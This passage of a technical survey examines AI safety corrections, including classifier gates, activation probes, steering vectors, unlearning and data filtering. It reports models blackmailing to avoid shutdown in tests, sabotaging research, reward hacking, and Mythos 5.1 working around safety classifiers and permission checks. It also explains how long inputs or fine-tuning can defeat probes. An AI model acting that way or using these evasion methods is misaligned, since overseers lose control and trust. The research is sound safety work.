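and blocks the exchange if the result is too high. Out of a million requests, about 55,000 went to the second stage and 500 would have led to a refusal. (The system ran in the background during this test, from December 2025 to January 2026.) OpenAI also uses a two-stage filter for biology, but its first stage checks only whether the topic is biology, while Anthropic's looks for jailbreaks.

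Averaging the probe's and the classifier's scores works well because the two make different mistakes. On about 7,000 recorded exchanges, their scores were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers, and combining them stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers did. The researchers chose the weights for each pair on the same exchanges they used to compare the pairs, which inflates the results a little, but equal weights did nearly as well. However, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often.

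The researchers set the thresholds on WildChat, aiming for a refusal rate of 0.1%, and then had people attack each complete system. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Relative computing cost | Refusals in real traffic |
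|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is that the last system uses about one fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier. If the system in the first row added roughly the 23.7% that Sharma and colleagues measured, the last one adds less than 1%.

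The gain in robustness is less certain because the counts are small. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The last three systems are too close to rank. The paper compares its refusal rate of 0.050% with the earlier 0.38%, but its own version of the older design had a rate of only 0.073%, and the cascade without a probe refused less than the final system. All four systems refused less than the 0.1% set on WildChat, and the lowest rate was just over a third of that. This is another example of a gate's firing rate depending on the traffic.

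### The biology classifier on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with much broader gates. It has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which only vetted partners could use, so the two products differ in their safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), requests about cybersecurity, most requests about biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities went to Claude Opus 4.8. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that this older model lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests.

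Earlier Claude models blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. Anthropic was no longer sure that this was enough, because well-resourced groups might want help with research that never mentions a weapon. In one test, Mythos models predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, and did better than specialized protein models. Gene therapy depends on the same skill. Anthropic estimates that waiting for a classifier that could reliably separate harmful uses from legitimate ones would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

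On average, these safeguards together fired in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic says that in the remaining sessions, Fable 5 performs essentially like Mythos 5. However, DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026) reports that several independent organizations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. A benchmark score that includes Opus 4.8's answers partly measures that weaker model.

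In August, Anthropic replaced the biology classifier with one that cut fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. Staff spent several weeks rewriting the constitution, describing harmless uses in detail so that they would be allowed, and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. They then produced new training data from the revised rules, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally flagged harmful and dual-use requests (those that could serve a beneficial or harmful purpose). Questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology should now usually reach Fable 5, and doctors and nurses can get more help with clinical work.

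Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, as did some probably harmless requests, as a safety margin. Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5 is still not usable for professional biology research or drug development.

The 85% figure doesn't measure how much the classifier improved, because developers can reduce fallbacks either by separating harmful requests from harmless ones more accurately or by letting more harmful requests through. Anthropic describes greater accuracy, but its announcement gives no miss rate, so outsiders can't rule out that more misses account for part of the drop. The fallback model had also improved by then, from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5. People whose harmless requests are flagged by mistake therefore get better help, but so do people whose requests are harmful, so correctly flagging a request protects less than it did. Anthropic says Opus 5 remains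 well short of Fable 5 in biology.

### Why some professions get most of the false firings

A gate can fire rarely on average across all sessions and still be nearly always on for a few people. Suppose 1% of users are biologists, and the gate fires in 90% of their sessions but only 0.1% of everyone else's. The average is then about 1%, below Anthropic's 5%, even though the product is close to useless for biologists.

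The chemical-weapons classifiers of Sharma and colleagues show this pattern. They added refusals in 0.38% of general traffic and 3.4% of chemistry conversations from WildChat. They wrongly flagged 1.5% of chemistry questions from MMLU and 26% of those from GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. If errors were independent, a chemist who asked five questions like those in GPQA would have a 78% chance of being wrongly blocked at least once.

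Expert questions are harder for a gate because legitimate and dangerous work share vocabulary, methods and materials. They often differ in a technical detail, which a small classifier may miss, or in the person's intent. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers generally made fewer of these errors at the same level of robustness, so part of the problem should shrink as classifiers improve. But a better classifier still can't detect intent that the conversation doesn't reveal. Anthropic gives the example of live vaccines, whose developers have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people against.

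The August revision may have made the burden more uneven. For example, professional researchers might have accounted for 10 of every 100 biology fallbacks, with the rest coming from students, patients and curious people. If the revision removed 85 fallbacks, all from the second group, the researchers' share would rise from a tenth to two thirds, even though they had as many fallbacks as before.

Whether researchers' blocked requests count as false firings depends on the scope. Anthropic defines dual-use research as in scope, so rerouting a virologist's vaccine work to Opus 5 is a correct firing by the company's definition, even though it hinders the virologist as much as a false firing would. A developer who measures *f* only against the official scope will leave this harm out of the comparison with an always-on correction.

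When the text of a request isn't enough to decide whether to allow it, a gate can use information about the person who sent it. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives life science professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive biology safeguards, and an earlier plan would let selected researchers use Fable 5 with the biology and chemistry safeguards removed. This moves part of the decision from the classifier to the people who approve applications. They can also make both kinds of error, by turning away a legitimate small laboratory or admitting someone with a convincing cover story.

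## Contexts the correction was not built for

Developers build a correction from a limited set of examples, and users then send inputs unlike any of them. If the correction has a gate, it may fail to detect the target concept in a new form. GRACE's gate, for example, misses most paraphrases of an edited question, and CAST's is least reliable where topics overlap. A correction can also activate when it should and still have the wrong effect. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, found that for several behaviors, a steering vector had the opposite of its intended effect on almost half of the inputs.

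These failures need different remedies. When a gate doesn't recognize a concept, the miss rate *m* in the cost formula rises, and developers can fix this by retraining the gate. If the correction itself has the wrong effect, a better gate only applies it more consistently. A record of when the gate fired helps tell the two apart, because if it fired and the answer was still bad, the gate wasn't the problem.

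### Short training prompts and very long inputs

Google DeepMind faced an unreliable gate when it built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained these probes on the hidden states that Gemini 2.5 Flash computes for short prompts, but Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens. To test the probes on long inputs, the researchers placed harmful requests before, after or between the contents of whole code repositories.

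The simplest probe scores every token and averages the scores. Suppose a harmful request has 50 tokens that score 10 each, all other tokens score −1, and the probe fires if the average is above zero. With 50 other tokens in the prompt, the average is 4.5 and the probe fires. With 900,000 other tokens of code around the same request, the average is almost exactly −1 and the probe does not fire.

An attention probe learns to weight some tokens more than others, but this only delays the problem until prompts get longer. If each harmful token counts 1,000 times as much as an ordinary one, 50 harmful tokens carry 98% of the weight in a prompt with 950 ordinary tokens. In a prompt with 900,000 ordinary tokens, they carry about 5%, and the weighted average is −0.42.

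Kramár and colleagues therefore tried probes that use the highest score in the prompt. Their MultiMax probe has several heads that each score the tokens differently, and it adds up the highest score from each head. Adding harmless text cannot lower that sum, but the probe tends to give false positives on long prompts, just as output classifiers do on long replies. For further experiments, they selected a compromise that takes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and uses the highest average. The table gives error rates in percent.

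| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Long ordinary prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Attacks rewritten as stories missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging probe | 99.1 | 0.5 | 63.3 | 47.6 |
| Attention probe | 87.9 | 0.0 | 35.9 | 43.4 |
| MultiMax probe | 0.4 | 7.8 | 30.5 | 44.8 |
| Ten-token windows | 3.0 | 1.2 | 26.3 | 42.5 |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.3 | 1.2 | 29.3 | 35.5 |
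| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier | 6.1 | 0.7 | 13.5 | 20.7 |

The window design cut the share of long attacks missed from 88% to 3% without training on any long examples. Kramár and colleagues write at one point that the attention probe fires too often on long inputs, but in their results it flagged no ordinary long prompts and missed most of the attacks. Training the attention probe on long prompts worked about as well as the window design but made training 22 times as expensive, because the hidden states of so many million-token prompts don't fit in the processors' memory.

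A new architecture helped much less with other inputs. The window probe missed about a quarter of the multi-turn attacks, which begin innocently and become malicious over several messages, even though its training data included conversations of this kind. It missed 42% of the attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories, which its training data did not include. Kramár and colleagues conclude that a probe needs both a suitable architecture and varied training data. The architecture can keep harmless text from obscuring a signal, but the probe still needs examples of that signal to learn to recognize it.

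Large language models handle unfamiliar inputs better, so the researchers also combined a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probe classifies prompts it scores very high or very low, and Flash classifies the rest. Sending about 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error rate than either classifier alone, although the margins of error were wide. Flash can correct the probe's mistakes only when the probe's score falls between those extremes. In the example above, the averaging probe gives the long attack a score of −1, the same as for a harmless prompt, so the attack would not be sent to Flash. Some language models are also poor backups; the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite missed 55% of the long attacks.

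### Detecting misuse within an agent's session

Tool use by AI agents is another unfamiliar context, where one session may mix harmful and harmless steps over many thousands of tokens. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* describes a probe that Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built for such sessions at Reflection AI. The probe reads the hidden states of Beam, the company's 501-billion-parameter model.

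The probe condenses each hidden state from 5,120 numbers to 64 and uses those 64 to update a memory of 128 numbers, so each token's score depends on what came earlier in the session as well as on the token itself. The probe has about 350,000 parameters, far fewer than Beam.

Most of the work went into the training data:

1. An automated attacker receives an objective, such as stealing credentials, and tries to get an agent to carry it out. It can follow up on partial progress, go back to an earlier point or change what a tool returns.
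2. The agent's commands either run in an isolated computer environment or go to a language model that makes up plausible results.
3. A judge model divides each session into chunks, such as one request or one action, and works through a fixed set of policy questions for each chunk. It labels the chunk harmful or harmless only if every plausible way of answering those questions leads to the same verdict.
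4. The researchers add sessions from real deployments and from outside vendors, for a total of just over a million labeled training chunks.

Labeling chunks matters if the gate should stop a harmful step and let the rest of the session continue. Alfano and colleagues compared probes on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, counting only thresholds that flag at most 10% of harmless material. In one matched comparison, a probe trained on chunk labels scored 0.900 at finding harmful requests, and one trained on a single label per session scored 0.641. The probe trained on session labels was slightly better at detecting whether a session contained any harm, scoring 0.958 compared with 0.947.

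With thresholds set to flag at most 5% of harmless validation sessions, the probe detected 93.1% of harmful chunks, while Kimi K3, a large language model that read the text, detected 72.7%. The probe also flagged more harmless chunks (10.8% compared with 7.2%), but it scored clearly higher across thresholds (0.884 compared with 0.781). The two were nearly equal on whole sessions, where the probe detected 94.1% of harmful sessions and Kimi K3 detected 92.6%. The test may also favor the probe, because the same judge labeled its training data and the test data. The probe could therefore learn the judge's labeling patterns, while Kimi K3 had only a written policy.

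The researchers measured how well the probe transfers by training versions of it on one kind of session and testing them on another. The table compares each version with a probe whose training data included the kind of session used in the test.

| Training data | Test data | Transferred probe | Comparison probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated tools | Real tools | 0.892 | 0.903 |
| Real tools | Simulated tools | 0.948 | 0.947 |
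| Agent run by DeepSeek V4.1 | Agent run by Beam | 0.897 | 0.926 |
| Automated attacks only | Deployment and vendor sessions | 0.698 | 0.836 |

Simulated tools were almost as good as real ones, and the small difference could be chance. This is useful to developers because they can simulate systems that would be hard to reproduce, such as a power plant's servers. The large loss is in the last row, where a probe trained only on automated attacks did much worse on sessions from other sources. The comparison probe was trained on a slightly smaller set that mixed all the sources, so its advantage came from variety rather than size. Training on the mixture lowered the score on automated attacks by only 0.007. This comparison is stronger evidence for varied training data than the Gemini results, where the window probe's failures on rewritten attacks could have other causes.

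The false-alarm rate also varied by source. At thresholds meant to flag 5% of harmless sessions, the probe flagged 0.56% of ordinary coding sessions, 6.9% of harmless deployment sessions and 19.3% of those from the vendor Gray Swan. The last figure comes from few sessions and could be off by ten points or more, but even without it the rate varied about twelvefold.

The probe was trained on long sessions and lost its lead on single requests, the opposite of the early Gemini probes' difficulty. On isolated cybersecurity prompts, it caught 78.7% of harmful ones and flagged 5.7% of harmless ones, while Kimi K3 caught 75.5% and flagged 2.9%. At strict limits on false alarms, all three language models in the comparison did better than the probe.

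### Steering vectors that work on some prompts and backfire on others

A steering vector may not have the same effect every time it is added, even if it is always on and so has no gate that could fail to trigger on a long prompt. Tan and colleagues tested this with 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, most of them about a model's personality and opinions. They steered Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B at seven strengths. For each question, they subtracted the model's score for the unwanted answer from its score for the wanted one, then measured how fast the difference rose with steering strength. They call this slope "steerability".

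Earlier studies had mostly reported averages, which can conceal failures. A vector with a steerability of 1.0 on one question and −0.8 on another strongly affects both answers and makes the second one worse, but its average of 0.1 looks like a weak effect in the right direction. For every behavior that Tan and colleagues tested, steerability varied widely and was negative for some questions.

Part of the variation came from the format of the questions. The researchers had randomized whether A or B marked the wanted answer so that the vector would not simply represent one letter. Even so, steering worked better when the wanted answer had a particular letter, which varied by behavior. The format explained much of the variation for some behaviors, but for others most of it remained unexplained.

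Tan and colleagues also added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behavior, as a company's system prompt or a user might. Vectors that had worked on the original prompts usually still worked, though less well on average, especially on Qwen. They transferred best when the unsteered model behaved similarly with and without the new instructions. This is a drawback because developers use steering to produce behavior that a model doesn't normally show.

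In a later master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) looked for the cause in the examples used to build the vector, studying 36 of these question sets with Llama 2 7B. A difference-of-means vector is the average of the differences between the examples in each pair. Braun found that steering was more reliable when these differences pointed in similar directions.

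An example with two pairs shows why this might be. If the pairs differ by (3, 4) and (4, 3), the average is (3.5, 3.5), which is about 8 degrees from each. If they differ by (3, 4) and (3, −4), the average is (3, 0), which is about 53 degrees from each. Adding (3, 0) to a hidden state moves it partly in the right direction but leaves out the larger component of each difference. Braun concludes that a single direction is too simple to represent some behaviors.

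Rewriting the examples did not solve the problem. Braun built vectors from seven styles of prompt. The vectors pointed in different directions, but they performed about equally well and tended to succeed or fail on the same behaviors. Steering was also more reliable when the vector better separated examples with the behavior from those without it. Developers can check both properties before steering, though the evidence comes from one small, old model answering multiple-choice questions.

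A gate would help with such a vector only if it could predict which questions the vector has the opposite effect on. A gate that only detected the relevant topic would still apply the vector to those questions.

### Safety training that worked only in chats

Retraining changes the weights that process every input, but the model can still learn to behave well only in situations like those in its training data. Anthropic found that its Claude 4 models sometimes resorted to blackmail in fictional tests where they worked as agents and were about to be shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this largely to safety training that consisted almost entirely of chats without tools. That training had been enough for chatbots but did not carry over to agents. Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more often when a test scenario gave the AI a different name, so part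 of the correction seemed to depend on the model recognizing itself as Claude.

Kutasov and colleagues first tried training Claude Sonnet 4 on dilemmas that resembled the tests. They generated situations in which an AI could reach its goal by unethical means and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which it did not use them. The table shows how often the model misbehaved after this training, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

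| Additional training data | Tokens | Misbehavior in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Dilemmas like those in the tests | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with more ethical reasoning in the replies | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set with ethical reasoning | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

In the last dataset, the user faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice. These conversations involve no tools and no threat to the AI, yet matching the improvement they produced in test results took 28 times as much training on dilemmas like those in the tests. The advice data also generalized better. Training on the test-like dilemmas did not reduce misbehavior in separate automated audits, while the model trained on advice had the best overall score in an older version of those audits.

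A correction that improves behavior only on the test can be worse than none, because the problem remains but the test no longer reveals it. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in a blackmail test, and it almost never resorted to blackmail. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have this training. The models differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

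Kutasov and colleagues think that explaining why an action is right teaches more than demonstrating it. The drop from 15% to 3% supports this fairly directly, since the kind of dilemma stayed the same and mainly the replies changed, but it only covers performance on the tests. The audit results can't separate the effect of the reasoning from that of the situations, because the datasets they compare differ in both. Another experiment suggests that the new situations weren't enough on their own. In the last step of making the advice data, Claude rewrote each reply to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave and why. Without that rewriting, the misbehavior rate was 19%, not much better than with no additional training.

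Other training that looked nothing like the tests also helped. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Even superficial variety made some difference. When the researchers added tool descriptions to ordinary safety chats and varied the system prompts more, misbehavior in the tests fell faster during training, even though the tools were useless for the tasks.

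These methods have not solved the problem in general. Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's attempts to shape Claude's character often affect its behavior in only a narrow range of situations. A company may therefore believe it has made an always-on correction when the model has in effect learned to apply the correction only in some contexts, much as it does during unlearning.

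Targeted training can transfer better than this. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents design training methods to reduce ten failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods also reduced these failures on a benchmark the agents had not used, in audits with longer conversations, and in models up to 4.7 times larger. The agents had to improve several benchmarks at once, which may have ruled out fixes that suited only one of them.

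What a model learned earlier can also determine how far a correction spreads. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about different intended values, then gave them identical alignment training. The models could still end up with different values. Developers therefore can't assume that a correction dataset that worked on one model will spread as far in the next.

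The contexts where a correction fails are hard to find because a fixed set of test questions covers few of them. Automated attacks find more failures, but often with strange prompts that no ordinary user would write. Anthropic has described a method between the two, called abstractive red-teaming. It searches for categories of ordinary questions, described in plain language, on which a model often departs from its intended character. Each category roughly describes where the correction stops working.

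### Narrow training with broad effects

The effects of training can also spread much further than developers intend. In early 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of replies that contained insecure code and did not mention the flaws. The resulting model sometimes gave malicious advice on subjects unrelated to programming or said that AI should enslave humans. They called this emergent misalignment. A developer who tested only the model's code would not have noticed it.

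Training on the same code did not make the model broadly malicious when the user in the training data asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class on computer security. The model seems to have learned from what the code implied about its author. OpenAI found a possible mechanism in the hidden states of models that did become misaligned, where features for a "misaligned persona" became more active. Steering a model toward one of these features increased the misalignment, and steering away from it reduced it.

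This may also explain why training on advice generalized further than training on test-like dilemmas. A model can learn to refuse blackmail in a familiar kind of story without changing in any other way, but good advice on many different problems is easier to explain by a general trait. Neither experiment tested this hypothesis, though it fits OpenAI's finding that a little more fine-tuning on good data reversed the misalignment, even when the data was unrelated to the original problem. Owain Evans, who directs the research group Truthful AI, considers stronger models more vulnerable to emergent misalignment, according to an interview summary by Qureshi (2026).

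#### Tying a trait to a training prompt

Inoculation prompting, which two groups of researchers published in October 2025, is meant to stop a trait from spreading by tying it to an explicit condition. Suppose a dataset teaches a useful skill, but its replies also have an unwanted trait. The developers give each example an instruction to show the trait, train the model, and then deploy it without the instruction.

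In one demonstration, every reply in the training data was in Spanish and in capital letters, and the researchers added an instruction to always speak Spanish during training. When the instruction was removed after training, the model wrote in capitals but still answered in English. This is probably because training changes the weights only to the extent that the model's predictions are wrong. With the instruction, the model already predicts Spanish, so it has little left to learn about the language, but it still has to learn to predict the capitals.

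Anthropic tested the idea on a more serious problem in November 2025. A model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks during training also became misaligned in other ways. When Anthropic told the model in the training prompt that cheating was acceptable, the model still cheated nearly all the time, but the broader misalignment fell by 75% to 90%. As with the insecure code, the effect of the behavior depended on whether the prompt made it legitimate.

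Inoculation prompting deliberately trains a model to show an unwanted trait only when given an instruction that should never occur in use. Developers have to know about the trait in advance to write the instruction. The model can also still show the trait, so a system prompt that happens to resemble the training instruction might bring it back.

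## Deliberate attempts to avoid a correction

An attacker can try to avoid a context-conditional correction by writing a request that its gate doesn't catch. If the gate misses the request, the original model answers it with all the abilities the correction was meant to restrain. An always-on correction has no trigger to avoid, but an attacker may be able to weaken it with a prompt or reverse it with further training.

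The claim about gates is entirely accurate for GUARD-IT, which passes any question its gate misses to the unmodified model. It is less accurate for commercial chatbots, where a request the classifier misses must still get past the model's refusal training. A harmful project may also need many requests, each of which gives the gate another chance to trigger.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the launch version of Claude Fable 5. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reports that the institute developed a bypass for single questions about software vulnerabilities within a few hours. After about two days, the bypass also worked for several malicious steps in a row, but the institute did not complete any long malicious task. The institute warned that these times don't measure how robust the safeguards are compared with others, because it had little time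 and was still adapting its methods to long tasks.

How well an always-on correction withstands deliberate attempts to avoid it depends on whether the correction is in the prompt or in the model's weights. *DUET* (2026) tested a standing prefix that made a model withhold material it was supposed to forget. On 500 questions, a score for how much of the material the model revealed fell from 39.99 to 4.52. Adversarial prompts raised the score to 37.62, close to the 40.59 the model scored under the same prompts without the prefix. The researchers also moved the correction into the weights by training a model to imitate the one with the prefix, and that model's score stayed low under adversarial prompts.

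Prompts can weaken corrections trained into a model's weights too. Most of the automated jailbreaks that Sharma and colleagues tested got past refusal training. Anthropic's reviewers found that Claude Mythos 5.1, without its additional safeguards, sometimes relaxed a limit it had set earlier in a long conversation.

### Three levels of access

How much protection a correction gives depends on what the attacker can access. The table shows what an attacker at each level of access must do to restore the original behavior.

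| Access | Gate at run time | Change to the weights | Knowledge left out of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat window only | Get past the gate | Override the change with a prompt | Supply the knowledge in the prompt |
| Fine-tuning on the company's servers | Get past a gate that may now work less well | Reverse the change by training | Teach the model the knowledge |
| Full access to the weights | Delete the gate | Reverse the change by training | Teach the model the knowledge |

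Some companies let customers fine-tune a model without giving them the weights. The gate still runs, but if it is a probe, it reads hidden states that fine-tuning has changed. Suppose a probe fires when a hidden state's component along some direction exceeds 2, and dangerous requests usually have a component of 3. If fine-tuning lowers that to 1.5, the probe won't fire, even though the answers may be as dangerous as before. This is an inference from how probes work, not a measured result. The company could retrain the probe for each fine-tuned model or use a classifier that reads only text. Anthropic's cybersecurity gate for Fable 5.1 has both a probe and a classifier, but the classifier only receives requests that the probe flags, so it would receive none if the probe stopped firing.

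Customers can unintentionally undo a change to the weights when they fine-tune a model. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this with circuit breaking. This method trains small additions to the weights so that hidden states on harmful text become perpendicular to what they were, while those on ordinary text stay the same. The protection quickly stopped working after the model was fine-tuned on Wikipedia text unrelated to the suppressed knowledge. A company that offers fine-tuning therefore has to retest its corrections afterward, even if it trusts the customer.

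An attacker who has the model's weights can run the model without any code that normally runs beside it. The remaining question is how much work it takes to undo a correction inside the weights.

A capable agent can also get around a gate by itself. Anthropic found that, in rare cases during internal use, Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks to finish a user's task. These cases, and even rarer ones in which it started other agents with permission checks disabled, made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. An agent that can change settings on the computer it works on may have more access than the person instructing it, so its gate needs to run somewhere the agent can't modify.

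### Whether unlearned knowledge comes back

An unlearned model may answer questions badly because the knowledge is gone or because it no longer uses that knowledge. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal strictly. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If unlearning has really removed this fact, the weights should be no different, apart from chance, from those of a model that had learned 1949 and then unlearned that. In symbols,

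I(*U*(θ); *Y*) = 0

where *Y* is the answer, θ the original weights, *U* the unlearning method and I the mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another.

Nobody can compute this for a large model, so Deeb and Roger used a practical test:

1. Collect facts that can't be guessed from one another, such as the years of unrelated events.
2. Apply an unlearning method to all of them.
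3. Retrain the model on four fifths of the facts, or 628 questions.
4. Test it on the remaining 157.

The retraining doesn't teach the model the answers tested in the last step, so if it gets them right, they must still have been in the weights. Deeb and Roger tried RMU, gradient ascent with a retain loss, and training on wrong answers, mainly on Llama 3 8B. They used historical dates, MMLU questions and WMDP questions, and set each method's strength so that accuracy on other material fell by at most 5%. After retraining, every method's accuracy on the held-out facts was at least 88% of what the original model scored after the same retraining.

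The 88% figure can overstate the recovery, because even a model with no knowledge would get some questions right by guessing. If the original model scored 60% on questions with four options, 88% of that would be 52.8%. Guessing would score 25%, which is already 42% of the original score. Counting only the score above the guessing level, the model in this example would have recovered about 79%, which is still most of the knowledge.

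Deeb and Roger also found that tests may overstate how durable unlearning is when the model learned the facts in a separate round of fine-tuning. TOFU is one such test, since it fine-tunes the model on facts about invented authors. A method that does well on TOFU might therefore produce less durable unlearning of something the model learned during its original training.

#### Training a new model on the old one's answers

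In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested whether training a model to behave as if it lacked an ability would remove the ability. They trained one small model on English and Korean text and another on English alone. Then they trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs on both languages until the two nearly matched. When they trained both models on Korean, the bilingual model relearned it much faster than the English-only model learned it. A third model, which started from random weights and learned to copy the same outputs, picked up Korean about as slowly as the English-only model.

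A model can therefore behave as if it had never seen the data while the knowledge remains easy to recover, and unlearning tests that compare only behavior can miss this. The result also suggests a remedy, which is to apply an ordinary unlearning method and then train a new model to imitate the unlearned model's outputs (distillation). The new model learns the behavior without inheriting the weights that still hold the old knowledge. With three unlearning methods, the distilled models relearned the knowledge more slowly than the models they imitated, in some cases almost as slowly as a model that had never had it.

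Training a new model from scratch is expensive, so Lee, Foote and colleagues also developed UNDO, which only partly erases the old one. It replaces the unlearned weights θ with

(1 − α)θ + αβ*N*

where *N* is random noise, β sets its scale and α determines how much of the old weights to erase. The damaged model then learns to imitate the undamaged one. A larger α makes the forgotten material harder to relearn but requires more training to repair the damage. In the language and arithmetic experiments, the strongest setting was about as durable as retraining on perfectly filtered data and took 60% to 80% of the compute.

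The results on WMDP were weaker. UNDO made Gemma-2-2B more resistant to relearning, but the model's MMLU score was 4.88% lower on average, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee, Foote and colleagues suspect they trained too little, since they used only 0.015% as much text as the model's original training. A large developer could test that explanation, but so far UNDO has shown a clear advantage only on small models and artificial tasks.

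#### Storing the weights at lower precision

People often quantize a model, which means rounding its weights so that it fits on cheaper hardware. In some experiments, this rounding has undone unlearning. For example, if the permitted values are 0.1 apart and unlearning changes a weight from 0.32 to 0.34, both values round to 0.3 and the change disappears. A change to 0.37 would survive, because 0.37 rounds to 0.4.

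Rounding a model's weights can restore what a correction removed, but not anything the model never learned. Developers usually keep the weight changes small to protect the model's other abilities, which also makes the changes easier to lose in rounding. Larger changes should survive rounding better, but they bring back the side effects that the retain loss is meant to prevent.

### Filtering the training data

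O'Brien and colleagues kept dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. Their method also uses a gate, but it acts on training documents instead of users' requests. A keyword filter flags any document with at least two terms from a list drawn from biology papers. In one version, the researchers discard every flagged document, which removes 8.42% of the main training data. In the other, a small classifier rechecks the flagged documents in the final phase of training and restores the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

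O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each and tested them on WMDP's biology questions. Always choosing the longest option gets 46% of those questions right, so a model can score well above the 25% expected from random guessing without any knowledge of biology. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version that doesn't present the options side by side, and the filtered models scored at about chance on it. Their performance on unrelated subjects did not noticeably fall.

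The filtered models then withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of related biology text. Most earlier safeguards had failed within a few dozen to several hundred steps. This was a far stronger test than earlier ones, but each run took only about 17 hours on two graphics processors, which a serious attacker could easily manage. The experiment doesn't show how much more training it would take to teach the models what the filtering had removed.

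Filtering also has to happen before training, so a developer who later discovers another dangerous topic has to start again or use a different method. It removes knowledge but not the ability to use it. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking stopped models from using such passages but, unlike filtering, failed under fine-tuning.

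This weakness can be useful if a company keeps its weights private. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving a filtered model access to a database of dual-use knowledge only when it is working for a trusted user. Most gated corrections leave the dangerous behavior in place when the gate stays off, but this one leaves the model without the knowledge, so an attacker would have to turn the gate on.

### The revision of Fable 5's cyber classifier

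Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a cybersecurity classifier that deliberately blocked many requests that were probably benign, to make it less likely that a harmful one would get through. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls these requests a safety margin. The company made this margin much larger than for any earlier model.

A margin also protects against small errors that an attacker causes. Suppose harmful requests score at least 0.7 and the classifier blocks anything above 0.3. If a bypass lowers every score by 0.2, harmful requests still score at least 0.5 and are blocked. The bypass only frees requests that were probably benign, such as one whose score drops from 0.4 to 0.2.

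Anthropic says this is roughly what happened in June 2026. Researchers at Amazon found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating how to exploit one. After learning of their report, the US government restricted foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 12, three days after launch. Anthropic couldn't verify users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. In its tests, several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

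Outside experts broadly agreed, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had seen Amazon's findings, said they involved defensive work rather than mass exploitation. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief, said the findings didn't appear unique to Anthropic's models. Neither was neutral about the dispute, since both had publicly criticized the government's response and Stamos had organized an open letter against it.

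Moussouris also predicted that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The company acknowledged that the classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how much more often. The 99% figure covers only that technique and is weak evidence of how the classifier handles others. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, tested the safeguards before and after the change and, according to Anthropic, considered both versions extraordinarily strong. The government lifted the restrictions on June 30.

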